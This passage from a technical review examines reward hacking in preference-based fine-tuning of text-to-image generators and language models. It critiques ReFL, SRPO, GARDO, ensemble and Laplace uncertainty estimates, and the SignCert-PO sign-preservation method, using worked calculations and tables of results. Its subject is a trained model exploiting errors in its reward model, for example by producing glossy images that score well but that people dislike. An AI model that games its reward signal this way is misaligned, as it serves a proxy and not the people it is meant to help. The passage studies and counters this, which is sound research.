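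These measurements come from a single training run, over which both quantities change. If sharpness rises and quality falls for unrelated reasons, and time accounts for 80% of the variation in each, their correlation will be −0.8 even if the remaining fluctuations are independent. Sharpness could also be a symptom of the generator moving away from the preference data, to places where the reward model may be both steeper and less accurate. A better test would compare images from the same checkpoint where the reward is sharp with those where it is flat, or compare runs that reached the same HPSv2 score with different sharpness. The RSA-FT results are stronger evidence than the correlations because they come from an intervention, but they don't separate the effect of flatter rewards from that of better optimisation.

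The judges are also reward models. *ReNO* (2024) notes that HPSv2 and PickScore both use the same type of pretrained image network, ViT-H/14, while ImageReward uses BLIP. Agreement between HPSv2 and PickScore may therefore reflect shared mistakes. Kim and Sim also ran a human study, but they describe it as supporting evidence only, because 17 evaluators were too few for firm conclusions.

In a larger study, Shen and colleagues trained FLUX on HPSv2.1 by several methods, and five people rated each model's image for each of 500 prompts. The methods included DanceGRPO, which is a score-function method, and the team's own Direct-Align and SRPO.

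| Model | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | Rated excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 22.93 | 1.178 | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 23.03 | 1.223 | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 1.118 | 29.4% |

All three reward models scored ReFL's images higher than the originals, but people gave them the top rating less often. If the 2,500 ratings of each model were independent, the fall in top ratings would be about four standard errors for ReFL and only about one for DRaFT-LV. Ratings of the same image are not independent, so both falls are less certain than that. Shen and colleagues also wrote their own versions of these two methods, which may not show the methods at their best. Even so, these results are a serious problem for any study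 that relies on PickScore and ImageReward to detect reward hacking. In Kim and Sim's tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, ReFL and DRTune improved all three scores even without RSA-FT.

DanceGRPO never differentiates the reward model, yet its images also got fewer top ratings, and Shen and colleagues describe them as often too glossy, with harsh highlights along edges. In this case, the reward model's scores were wrong as well as its gradients. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found high-scoring images with unrealistic artefacts under every type of reward it studied.

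SRPO deals with such biases by subtraction. Reward models like HPSv2 compute roughly the dot product of an image embedding, f(y), and a text embedding, C. SRPO scores the same image with two versions of the prompt, one with a desirable phrase added and one with an undesirable phrase, and trains on the difference, f(y)·(C₁ − C₂). Any preference that doesn't depend on the wording, such as a general liking for red, cancels from both the score and its gradient. Direct-Align alone, which allows early steps to be trained without the long chain of derivatives, did worse than the original model, so the subtraction seems to account for most of the gain. However, somebody has to choose the phrases, and phrases about realism train the generator towards one of the qualities that the annotators were rating. The method also worked less well for styles that were rare in the reward model's data, and "cyberpunk"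 images developed grid-like artefacts.

Earlier human evidence was more favorable to ReFL. In *ImageReward*, people preferred Stable Diffusion 1.4's images after ReFL training to the original model's 53–59% of the time, depending on the reward model and the prompts. When the same reward models instead picked the best of 64 images from the original generator, people preferred the picks 67–74% of the time. But with ImageReward as the reward model, picking from 64 also raised the score more than twice as much as ReFL did, so the comparison doesn't show that the scores were more reliable than the gradients.

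### Doing without the derivative

*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. For each prompt, its method generates two similar images from the same starting noise, with small random variations added during denoising. It multiplies the difference between the images, Δy, by the difference in their scores, Δr, to get a direction towards the better image. It then shifts every denoising step in that direction.

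For small differences, Δr is approximately ∇r·Δy, so the product Δr Δy averages to Σ∇r, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the image differences. If the generator's images never vary in some direction, Σ is zero in that direction, so the method filters out the reward model's slope there.

McAllister and colleagues compared versions of this method on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The reward combined PickScore with a vision-language model's judgement of whether the image matched the prompt. The figures are the highest scores on a separate test of prompt alignment.

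| Training signal | Highest alignment score |
|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO (a score-function method) | 79.56 |
| Paired image differences | 84.25 |
| Exact input gradient, applied directly to every step | 83.73 |
| Exact input gradient, backpropagated through the steps | 68.78 |

Replacing the image differences with the exact input gradient had little effect. Backpropagating that gradient through the denoising steps caused most of the damage. So in this experiment the long chain of derivatives was a much bigger problem than the reward model's own gradient. However, the test measures whether an image shows what the prompt asked for, so it could easily miss the glossy textures that people disliked in FLUX. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) keeps the derivative but replaces the chain with a simpler path that bounds memory use and the size of the gradient.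 It reports consistent gains on three generators.

Avoiding the derivative also doesn't guarantee clean images. After long training, Flow-GRPO produced grid-like artefacts that came and went. McAllister and colleagues attribute its drift in style to noisy updates, which push the generator in random directions that don't affect the reward. They never saw the grids with their own method, which reached a chosen reward level 19 times faster in one configuration. Their method still depends on the reward model's scores, so it can't correct a mistaken preference that affects both images. In a prototype without a reward model, one of them judged 3,200 pairs of newly generated images over about four hours. They show only example images from this run, so it shows that such training is possible but not how well it works.

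### Limiting how far the generator moves

Another approach accepts that the reward model has errors and restricts where training can take the generator. A KL penalty does this, but it holds back good changes along with bad ones. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, apply it only to the images whose scores look least trustworthy. They rank each image within its batch by the training reward and by two other reward models, and define

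uncertainty = (share of the batch it beats on the training reward) − (average share it beats on the others).

GARDO assigns an uncertainty of 0.55 to an image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 40% on the other rewards. In GARDO's experiments, penalising roughly the most uncertain 10% of images was enough to prevent reward hacking. GARDO also updates the reference model periodically so that the penalty doesn't block further progress, and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of the group. Because it uses score-function updates, it checks the reward models' scores but not their gradients.

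GARDO's two extra reward models, ImageReward and a predictor of aesthetic quality, are small and add little computation, but GARDO can only detect errors that they don't share. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, both scored ReFL's images higher on average than the originals, but people gave ReFL's images fewer top ratings. Ranking within a batch also can't reveal a fault that every image in the batch has.

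The KL penalty for flow models is usually a squared difference between the old and new velocities, so it penalises a new path from noise to image even if the final images are the same. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee et al., 2026) instead adds to each image's reward a term that depends on the whole set of generated images. In one version, an image gains reward for being close to the original model's images and loses it for being close to the new model's other images. The method doesn't differentiate through this term or the reward model.

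At the same reward, this method reduced drift by up to 12% and increased diversity by up to 29% compared with a KL penalty, with 1% to 7% more training time in the two highlighted cases. The rewards in those tests measured whether the right objects appeared and whether text was legible. The results show that the method limits side effects, but not whether it does so with a reward model fitted to human preferences. If such a model scores glossy images higher, the generator's images can still become glossier whenever the gain in score outweighs the penalty.

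## How can uncertainty about a gradient be calculated?

GARDO treats an image's score as uncertain when other reward models rank the image lower. Another approach is to calculate how precisely the preference comparisons determine each slope. This is simplest when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, as it is for a linear layer on top of a frozen language model.

### The range of weights that fit

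Let f(y) be the list of an output's features and w the list of weights, so that r(y) = wᵀf(y). Before seeing any comparisons, assume that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. This assumption is the prior, and λ is its precision. In comparison i, the chosen output's features differ from the rejected output's by d_i, and under the Bradley-Terry model the chance of that choice is p_i = σ(wᵀd_i). Multiplying the prior by all of these probabilities gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each set of weights is in light of the comparisons. Its negative logarithm is, up to a constant,

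½λ‖w‖² + Σ log(1 + exp(−wᵀd_i)).

This distribution has no simple formula, so the Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature at the peak. Ordinary fitting with a penalty on large weights finds the peak, ŵ. The curvature comes from differentiating twice. As a function of z, log(1 + e^(−z)) has the second derivative p(1 − p), where p = σ(z), and z = wᵀd_i changes with w at the rate d_i. The curvature is therefore

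H = λI + Σ p_i(1 − p_i) d_i d_iᵀ,

and the covariance matrix of the weights is approximately H⁻¹.

Each comparison adds information only along its own feature difference. It adds most when the outcome was hard to predict, since p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even contest but only about 0.01 for a choice that was 99% certain. If the compared outputs never differ in some direction, the variance there stays at 1/λ. For the reward model trained without any insults, reporting the insult weight as 0 ± 1 shows that the data contain no information about insults, whereas a weight near zero reported alone could be misread as indifference to them.

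Both kinds of gradient are linear in the weights, so their covariances follow from the covariance of the weights. If J(y) is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the output, the input gradient is J(y)ᵀw and its covariance is J(y)ᵀH⁻¹J(y).

For the policy gradient, sample G responses to a prompt. Let f_j be the features of response j, f̄ the average of the group, and s_j the direction in parameter space that makes response j more likely. The response's advantage is wᵀ(f_j − f̄), so the estimated policy gradient is

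g = (1/G) Σ s_j (f_j − f̄)ᵀw = Mw,

and its covariance is MH⁻¹Mᵀ. The matrix M records how the features change, on average, as each policy parameter changes. Sampling more responses makes M more accurate but leaves H⁻¹ as it was, because only comparisons provide information about the weights.

If a policy has billions of parameters, the gradient's full covariance matrix is too large to store, but the variance along one chosen direction v can still be calculated as vᵀMH⁻¹Mᵀv. This requires only H and the vector Mᵀv, which has one number per feature. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so its gradient is not linear in the reward model's weights. Its uncertainty can be estimated by drawing many sets of weights from the normal approximation, computing the gradient for each and measuring the spread.

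### A worked example

Suppose there are two features and the prior gives each weight a variance of 1. In 100 comparisons, the answers differ only in the first feature, by one unit, and people choose the answer with more of it 80 times. In another 4 comparisons, the answers differ only in the second feature, also by one unit, and people choose the answer with more of it 3 times.

At the peak, the prior's pull towards zero balances the pull of the data. For the second feature this means w = 3 − 4σ(w), which gives w = 0.51. The predicted probability is then 0.62, so each comparison adds 0.62 × 0.38 ≈ 0.235 to the curvature. The total curvature is 1 + 4 × 0.235 = 1.94, and the standard deviation is 1/√1.94 = 0.72. The same steps for the first feature give a curvature of 17.8.

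| Feature | Comparisons | In favour | Weight | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 80 | 1.31 ± 0.24 | less than one in a million |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 0.51 ± 0.72 | 24% |

The approximation is good here. Integrating the exact posterior numerically puts the chance of the wrong sign for the second feature at 23%.

An optimiser that changes both features freely would follow the fitted gradient, which points 21° away from the first feature's axis. Moving the second weight by one standard deviation either way changes that angle to −9° or 43°. Reducing the chance that the second weight has the wrong sign to 1% would take about 86 comparisons on that feature, if the estimated weight stayed the same.

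Even with the same reward model and comparisons, the reliability of the policy gradient depends on which features a parameter changes. If raising a parameter increases both features by one unit, the gradient is 1.81 ± 0.76 and has a 0.8% probability of having the wrong sign. If raising it increases the first feature by one unit and decreases the second by two, the gradient is 0.30 ± 1.46 and the probability of a wrong sign is 42%.

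The prior also matters when data are scarce. Raising its standard deviation from 1 to 10, with the same data, barely changes the first weight, which becomes 1.39 ± 0.25. The second weight becomes 1.08 ± 1.14, and its chance of having the wrong sign falls from 24% to 17%.

### Gaussian processes

A linear reward has the same weights everywhere, so whatever the comparisons reveal about three-paragraph answers applies with equal confidence to thirty-paragraph ones. A Gaussian process drops this assumption. It is a probability distribution over functions, defined by a kernel k(x, x′) that gives the covariance between the function's values at two points. A common choice is

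k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²)).

Here, s is the typical size of the reward. The length scale ℓ determines how far apart two outputs must be before their rewards are almost unrelated.

Chu and Ghahramani fitted Gaussian processes to comparisons in 2005, using the Laplace approximation. Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026), in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, work out what the fitted process implies about the reward's derivatives. They use the normal distribution's cumulative curve instead of the logistic function to turn a reward difference into a probability. Let X be the list of all compared outputs, K the prior covariance matrix of their rewards, and f̂ their most probable rewards given the comparisons. Let C be the curvature that the comparisons contribute, which plays the same part as the sum in H. At any output x, the gradient then has approximately

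mean = ∇k(x, X) K⁻¹ f̂,

covariance = ∇∇′k(x, x) − ∇k(x, X) (K + C⁻¹)⁻¹ ∇k(X, x).

These formulas hold because a derivative is a limit of differences, and differences between jointly normal quantities are also normal. The first term of the covariance is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is how much the comparisons reduce it. Far from every compared output, ∇k(x, X) approaches zero, so the expected slope also approaches zero and the slope's standard deviation approaches its prior value, which for this kernel is s/ℓ in every direction.

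A small example shows how much the result depends on ℓ. Suppose outputs are single numbers, s is 1, and many comparisons have established that the reward at 0.75 is exactly 0.5 higher than at 0.25. The average slope between those points is then 1. The table gives the estimated slope halfway between them.

| Length scale | Slope before any data | Slope after the comparisons | Chance of the wrong sign |
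|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 ± 2 | 1.12 ± 0.20 | negligible |
| 0.1 | 0 ± 10 | 0.55 ± 9.9 | 48% |

With the longer length scale, the function cannot change direction between the two points, so the comparisons determine the slope. With the shorter one, it could rise and fall several times between them, so the comparisons provide almost no information about the slope at the midpoint. Assuming a length scale of 0.5 also rules out the sine ripple from the earlier examples almost entirely, before anyone has checked for it.

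Engineers usually choose the length scale that makes the observed choices most probable, but several length scales may fit sparse comparisons about equally well. A standard deviation computed with one fixed length scale leaves out this uncertainty. Menn and colleagues tested their methods on artificial functions of 8 to 96 variables, both with the correct kernel settings and with settings learned from the comparisons. Their method that steps along the estimated gradient was sensitive to learning these settings.

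The Laplace approximation adds its own error. Menn and colleagues show that the error in the expected gradient is ∇k(x, X)K⁻¹δ, where δ is the exact average reward at each compared output minus the approximate average. Small errors in the reward can therefore cause large errors in its slope. For example, if two compared outputs are 0.05 apart, and the approximation makes one reward 0.01 too high and the other 0.01 too low, the slope between them is off by about 0.4.

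Such errors are most likely when there are few comparisons and the posterior is lopsided. In an example with seven noise-free comparisons from *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020), the approximation heavily underestimates both the average reward and the range of plausible rewards at one of the points examined. Expectation propagation, an alternative that approximates each comparison's contribution separately, is more accurate than the Laplace approximation but slower, according to *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020). Menn and colleagues distrusted their own covariances enough that one of their methods uses only the expected gradient and curvature, although a version that accounted for uncertainty already existed for ordinary numerical data.

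### Disagreement between reward models

If fitting adjusts the whole network, the last layer's weights are only a small part of the parameters being estimated. For a network with a billion parameters, the matrix H would have 10¹⁸ entries. Researchers therefore often train several reward models, called an ensemble, and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty.

The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard deviation of the scores that the members of an ensemble give to one response. For policy training, this can overstate or understate the uncertainty in the gradient. An example with two members scoring four responses to each of two prompts can show both errors.

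| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, member A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Prompt 1, member B | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Prompt 2, member A | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Prompt 2, member B | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

On the first prompt, the members' scores differ by 6 for every response, but the advantages are identical, so both members would produce the same update. On the second prompt, the scores for each response differ by at most 0.2, but the advantages are exactly opposite, and so are the updates. A check on raw scores would flag the first prompt and pass the second. With GRPO, the second prompt would then count as much as the first.

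It is better to compare the members' advantages, and best to compare the directions of their gradients. For a score-function method, all the members should score the same sampled responses, so that sampling noise doesn't look like disagreement. Their gradients then differ only in the advantages. If a_A and a_B are two members' lists of advantages and S is the matrix of dot products between the directions s_j, the dot product of their gradients is a_AᵀSa_B/G². One can therefore calculate the angle between any two members' updates without a separate backward pass through the policy for each member. For image generators, each member needs its own backward pass from the score to the pixels, and one measures the angles between the resulting input gradients.

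Small ensembles measure uncertainty poorly. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%, which affects any method that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the score. By the same formula, the error is 47% for ten members and 32% for twenty. Agreement among members about a weight's sign is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the worked example, the second weight has a 76% chance of being positive, so five independent draws from the posterior would all be positive about 25% of the time.

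The members of an ensemble usually aren't draws from a posterior. Suppose an engineer trains ten linear reward models on the worked example's comparisons, with the same penalty on large weights, until the loss stops falling. The loss has a single minimum, so all ten give the second feature a weight of 0.51. The models don't disagree at all, while the Laplace approximation gives ±0.72. To get useful disagreement, the engineer has to add variation, for instance by training each member on a different random sample of the comparisons or by pulling each member's weights towards a different random starting point.

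### Ten identically configured reward models

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) measured the disagreement among ten reward models trained with identical settings on the same set of about 50,000 comparisons. The models were tested on the chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning sections of RewardBench. The variance of the ten scores for a preferred answer was mostly between 3 and 14, with an average above 4, so their standard deviation was typically about 2.

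Banerjee and colleagues checked whether the models differed only by constants by calculating the variance of the score difference between the preferred and rejected answers, from which constants cancel. This variance was also substantial, so constants aren't the whole explanation, but the models could still differ mainly in scale. If three models score the preferred answer 1, 2 and 3 points higher than the rejected one, the variance is 1, though all three rank the answers in the same order. The researchers don't report how often the ten models ranked the answers differently, and they don't compare advantages or gradients.

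How the ten models were trained also affects what their disagreement means. The researchers first trained a whole network, Gemma-2B-it, with one linear layer that produced the score. They then added nine more linear layers, froze the rest of the network, and trained all ten layers together for half a pass through the data. The ten "models" are therefore ten sets of 2,048 weights on the same features. Because each pass through the frozen network supplies all ten layers, they are trained on the same comparisons in the same order, and they disagree mainly because their starting weights differ. Longer training or smaller starting weights could reduce the disagreement without new preference data.

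Banerjee and colleagues use the variance to limit how far the policy moves. They multiply each response's KL penalty by the variance of its scores, σ²(y), so raising the probability of a response with an uncertain score increases the penalty more. They prove that if each response's score has an independent normal error of known variance, a simplified version of the method is no more likely than ordinary training to produce a policy worse than the reference. In an example with three possible responses, the probability of ending up worse than the reference fell from 39% to 0.15%.

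They also give a formula for the best policy under the variance-weighted penalty, with probabilities proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/(βσ²(y))). This formula can't be right in general, because adding a constant to every score leaves the optimisation problem unchanged but changes the formula's policy whenever the variances differ between responses. The error doesn't affect the experiments, which optimise the penalised score directly.

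In the experiment with the ten linear layers, GPT-2 was trained eighty times with ordinary PPO and eighty times with the variance-weighted penalty. A larger reward model scored the results.

| Result | Ordinary PPO | Variance-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance between the trained policies | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Policies worse than the reference | 29% | 5% |

The averages don't differ significantly, so the method's benefit is fewer bad outcomes. This benefit shrinks when all the responses are about equally uncertain, because the method then amounts to an ordinary KL penalty. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) found this in simulations in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, an earlier version of the work. The method reduced the standard deviation of the policy's return from 0.13 to 0.04 when the variances ranged from 3 to 100, but only from 0.14 to 0.12 when they ranged from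 70 to 100.

The experiment doesn't test the risk that the theorem describes. The theorem concerns the chance that a reward model is wrong, but all 160 policies learned from the same ten layers, so they differ because of randomness in policy training. A proper test would fit a new ensemble to a fresh sample of comparisons for each policy.

The assumption of independent errors is also hard to defend for linear layers that share their features. If the weight on length is too high, every long answer gets too high a score. Shared errors like this remain in a policy gradient when independent errors average out. A separate variance for each response can't represent them, but the matrix H⁻¹ can, because the covariance between two responses' scores is f_1ᵀH⁻¹f_2.

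### Which method works best?

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of attaching uncertainty to a language reward model:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model;
- an ensemble of 8 adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change the language model's internal features;
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network 20 times and measures how much the score varies;
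- a linear layer with the Laplace approximation.

It trained each of them on three preference datasets of roughly 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. The language models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Some were general-purpose, and others had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

Each method gives every answer a range of plausible scores. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the two answers' ranges don't overlap, and its main measure increases with confident correct predictions and decreases with confident wrong ones. The Laplace method did best on this measure in most settings, but did worse than the ensemble of small networks on one dataset, UltraFeedback.

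The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that freeze the language model did much better on models already trained on preferences. On general-purpose models, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can change the features. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the study attributes to overconfidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) found that dropout and ensembles performed inconsistently across three preference datasets.

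These results concern scores, so they may not apply to gradients. *RewardUQ* deliberately left out policy training, and its measure of confidence treats each answer's score separately. Suppose the worked example had a third feature that describes only the prompt and equals 3 for both answers. The answers never differ in this feature, so its weight stays at 0 ± 1. If answer A has one unit of the first feature and answer B has none, A scores 1.31 ± 3.01 and B scores 0 ± 3. These ranges overlap, so the prediction counts as unconfident. But only the difference between the scores affects training, and the prompt feature cancels out of it, leaving 1.31 ± 0.24. *RewardUQ* recognises this problem for ensembles and trains their members to centre their scores around zero, a step that it says others often overlook and that the Laplace method lacks.

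To save computation, *RewardUQ* also leaves out the factors p(1 − p) when calculating H. Since these factors are never larger than 0.25, this overstates the information in every comparison at least fourfold. In the worked example, leaving them out would reduce the second weight's standard deviation from 0.72 to 0.45 and the chance of the wrong sign from 24% to 13%. Rescaling all the uncertainties afterwards can correct the average, but a choice that was 99% certain still counts as much as a 50–50 choice, which provides 25 times as much information.

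### Errors that every member shares

The methods in this section measure how much the gradient could vary under a set of assumptions, but not how wrong it could be because of errors in those assumptions. In an ensemble, for example, each member's slope error has a part common to all members and an individual part. If the shared part has a standard deviation of 1 and the individual part 0.5, the members' slopes will have a spread of about 0.5. The average of ten members will then seem accurate to within 0.16, but its actual error will typically be about 1. Adding more members makes the average seem more accurate but doesn't reduce the shared error.

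Shared errors can come from the people who made the comparisons. If judges favour long answers regardless of quality, every method will calculate a positive slope for length, and more comparisons will only reduce the calculated uncertainty. Shared errors can also come from gaps in the data, if all the ensemble members extrapolate in the same way. Several networks fitted to the feeding robot's trajectories would probably all have assigned higher reward to moving the spoon past the patient's mouth. Hahami and colleagues also warn that ensemble members can share failure modes, and that a variance is useful only if it tracks the reward model's actual epistemic uncertainty.

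Errors in the features are the most serious problem for input gradients. Suppose again that the true reward is x and that a pretrained feature equals x + 0.02 sin(100x). With enough comparisons, the Laplace approximation might give the weight as 1.00 ± 0.01. Where the feature slopes down most steeply, the reward model's slope is then −1.00 ± 0.01, while the true slope is +1. The weight estimate is correct, but the calculation treats the feature as exact, so the uncertainty is far too small for a slope with the wrong sign. A Gaussian process defined on this feature, or an ensemble of linear layers that share it, would have the same problem.

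Ensembles whose members have different features can reveal some of these errors. The adapters in *RewardUQ* give the members somewhat different features, though all of them start from the same language model. Starting each member from a different pretrained model would reveal more, since two networks are unlikely to have ripples in the same places. But the members would still learn from the same comparisons, so they would probably all pick up the judges' preference for length.

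## How can one tell whether a single response is being pushed the right way?

An engineer can apply the previous section's calculations to a single response by estimating how likely its advantage is to have the wrong sign. If the sign is wrong, that response's term in the update makes a bad response more likely or a good one less likely. Ono and colleagues assume that flipped signs often cause reward hacking, and their training method looks for the responses whose signs would flip most easily.

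### What the sign decides

For one prompt, the update adds up the directions s_k that make each sampled response more likely, weighted by the advantages A_k. A small step of size η changes the log-probability of response j by about

η Σ A_k (s_k · s_j), summed over all the sampled responses k.

Response j's own term is ηA_j‖s_j‖². A squared length can't be negative, so the sign of the advantage A_j determines whether this term raises or lowers the response's probability. But the contributions from other responses can outweigh it.

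The four responses from the first section have advantages of +1.5, +0.5, 0 and −2.0. If every direction has length 1 and only the second and fourth overlap, with a dot product of 0.5, then the second response's own term is +0.5 and the fourth contributes −2.0 × 0.5 = −1.0. The sum is −0.5, so the update makes the second response less likely even though its advantage is positive.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured this effect on maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For each problem they sampled eight responses, made a single GRPO update from the original parameters, and checked how the log-probability of the correct responses had changed. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, correct responses became less likely on a significant share of the problems.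 The wrong responses to the worst-affected problems were often nearly correct, so penalising them also penalised steps they shared with the correct ones. Ignoring all negative advantages raised the log-probability of correct responses much more on many problems, but lowered average performance by 1.3% in a full training run. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) finds the same problem in agents that use tools, and proves that it worsens when wrong responses resemble correct ones.

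The sign also doesn't show how large an error is. A wrong sign on an advantage of 0.01 does little harm, but a large error can shift the group mean enough to flip the signs of other responses' advantages, as in the earlier example of a misscored response. Ono and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### The sign-preservation radius

Ono and colleagues measure how far the reward model's weights would have to move before a response's advantage changed sign. They consider only the last layer's weights, w. As in the previous section, a response with features f_j in a group with average features f̄ then has the advantage

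A_j = wᵀ(f_j − f̄).

Changing the weights by δ changes this advantage by δᵀ(f_j − f̄), which by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality is at most ‖δ‖ · ‖f_j − f̄‖ in size. The sign therefore can't change as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖f_j − f̄‖.

They call this the certified sign-preservation radius. The idea comes from randomized smoothing, a technique that guarantees that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within some distance of a given one.

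The radius also equals ‖w‖ |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between w and f_j − f̄. It is large when a response differs from the group mainly in ways that affect its score, and small when most of the differences hardly affect the score, because a small change in the weights could then make them affect it more.

For example, take the two weights from the previous section, 1.31 ± 0.24 and 0.51 ± 0.72. Compared with the group average, response A has one more unit of the first feature, and response B has 2.57 more units of the second.

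| Response | Difference from the group mean | Advantage | Radius | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | +1.31 | 1.31 | less than one in a million |
| B | (0, 2.57) | +1.31 | 0.51 | 24% |

Ordinary training would push both responses up equally hard. The radius correctly shows that B's sign is less reliable, though it suggests a much smaller difference than the probabilities in the last column do.

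Those probabilities come from the Laplace approximation. Dividing |A_j| by the posterior standard deviation of A_j gives a number z_j, and the chance of a wrong sign is Φ(−z_j), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Ono and colleagues show that the radius equals z_j if one measures changes in the weights relative to their posterior uncertainty instead of as ordinary distances. But the posterior depends on the preference data, which suppliers of reward models often don't release, while the ordinary radius can be computed from just the last layer's weights and the sampled responses.

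The drawback is that the radius treats all the weights as equally uncertain, so a response with a larger radius can be more likely to have the wrong sign. Suppose people chose the answer with more of one feature in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and the answer with more of another feature in 4 out of 4. With the same prior as before, the weights are 0.40 ± 0.06 and 1.04 ± 0.75. A response with one extra unit of the first feature has a radius of 0.40 and almost no chance of a wrong sign. A response with one extra unit of the second has a radius of 1.04 but an 8% chance of a wrong sign.

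### How the radius changes the update

The training method, Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), replaces each advantage with the least favourable value it could take if the weights moved by up to ε:

Ã_j = A_j (1 − ε/Δ_j).

For ε = 0.6, response A's advantage falls from 1.31 to 0.71, and response B's falls from 1.31 to −0.23, so the update now pushes B down. The direction of the push reverses for every response whose radius is below ε, and SignCert-PO sets ε in each batch so that a chosen fraction q of the responses fall below it. With q = 0.4, the setting that worked best for the smallest policy, the update pushes 40% of the responses against the sign of their original advantage.

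Ono and colleagues describe the method as down-weighting unreliable responses, but it also reverses the push on some of them, a stronger step that the probabilities don't justify. Under the Laplace approximation, the estimated sign of an advantage is always at least as likely to be right as wrong, so the reversed direction is never more likely to be correct. The reversed pushes also don't shrink to zero for the most ambiguous responses. A response with an advantage barely above zero is pushed down by about ε‖f_j − f̄‖, and one barely below zero is pushed up by the same amount. Setting negative weights to zero would be milder, and comparing the two approaches would show whether the reversals help.

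### Why a single worst case can't separate the responses

A more conventional way to guard against a faulty reward model is to find the weights within distance ε of the fitted weights w that give the policy the lowest average score, and to train the policy with those. For a linear layer, they are w − εu, where u is the unit vector along the average features of the policy's responses. Each response's score then falls by ε times the component of its features along u, regardless of how reliable its advantage is.

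Suppose the policy's responses average three units of the first feature in the example and none of the second. With ε = 0.6, the first weight falls from 1.31 to 0.71 and the second stays at 0.51. The correction nearly halves response A's reliable advantage, to 0.71, and leaves response B's unreliable advantage at 1.31. If the average consists mostly of a feature that describes the prompt, the correction cancels out of the advantages and has almost no effect. Taking the worst case of the summed advantages doesn't work either, because they sum to zero whatever the weights are.

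SignCert-PO avoids this by taking a separate worst case for each response. No single reward model could be wrong in all of those ways at once, so the method is more pessimistic than its assumptions require, as Ono and colleagues acknowledge.

An artificial problem with eight possible responses illustrates the difference. The reward model scores two of them highest, but their true advantages are negative. Ordinary training settled on those two. The shared penalty, at the best of twenty strengths, partly prevented this, and SignCert-PO reached the highest true reward. The two bad responses were also the furthest from the group in feature space, which gave them small radii, but this may not be true of the responses involved in real reward hacking.

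### Does a larger radius mean a more reliable sign?

To test the radius on a language model, Ono and colleagues used a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to generate eight summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts. They added random noise, about a tenth the size of a typical parameter, to every parameter of the reward model and recorded how often each advantage kept its sign over ten attempts. The rank correlation between the radius and this frequency was 0.72, or 0.67 when they added noise to the input embeddings instead. The correlation for parameter noise stayed stable during policy training.

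These results suggest that the radius is informative about more than the last layer, but the guarantee covers only that layer. The rest of the network adds to an advantage's sensitivity to the parameters, so to first order the radius for the whole reward model is never larger than the certified one, and may be much smaller. Random noise also rarely points in the most damaging direction, which a certificate is supposed to cover.

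A sign can be stable and still wrong. If the reward model learned from biased judges to give length a large weight, a response of unusual length would have a large radius and perhaps an undeserved positive advantage. Ono and colleagues tested correctness by comparing the signs with those of a gold reward model, and agreement was higher for responses with larger radii. But the gold model had also labelled the training comparisons, so this test can't detect errors that come from human judges.

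The share of responses whose signs disagreed with the gold model grew steadily during ordinary training with Dr. GRPO but stayed substantially lower under SignCert-PO. The fitted reward model also ranked pairs of the policy's own responses more accurately under SignCert-PO, averaging 62.8% over training compared with 52.9% under Dr. GRPO. Both methods used the same reward model, so the improvement comes from the policy staying among responses that the reward model ranks more accurately.

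### What it does for the trained policy

The main experiments cover summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and following general instructions (AlpacaFarm). The table shows how often the gold model preferred a policy's response to a reference response. The last column gives the best result among three rival methods that also try to account for reward model errors.

| Task and policy | Before training | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO | Best rival |
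|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | **60.0%** | 47.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% | **78.3%** |
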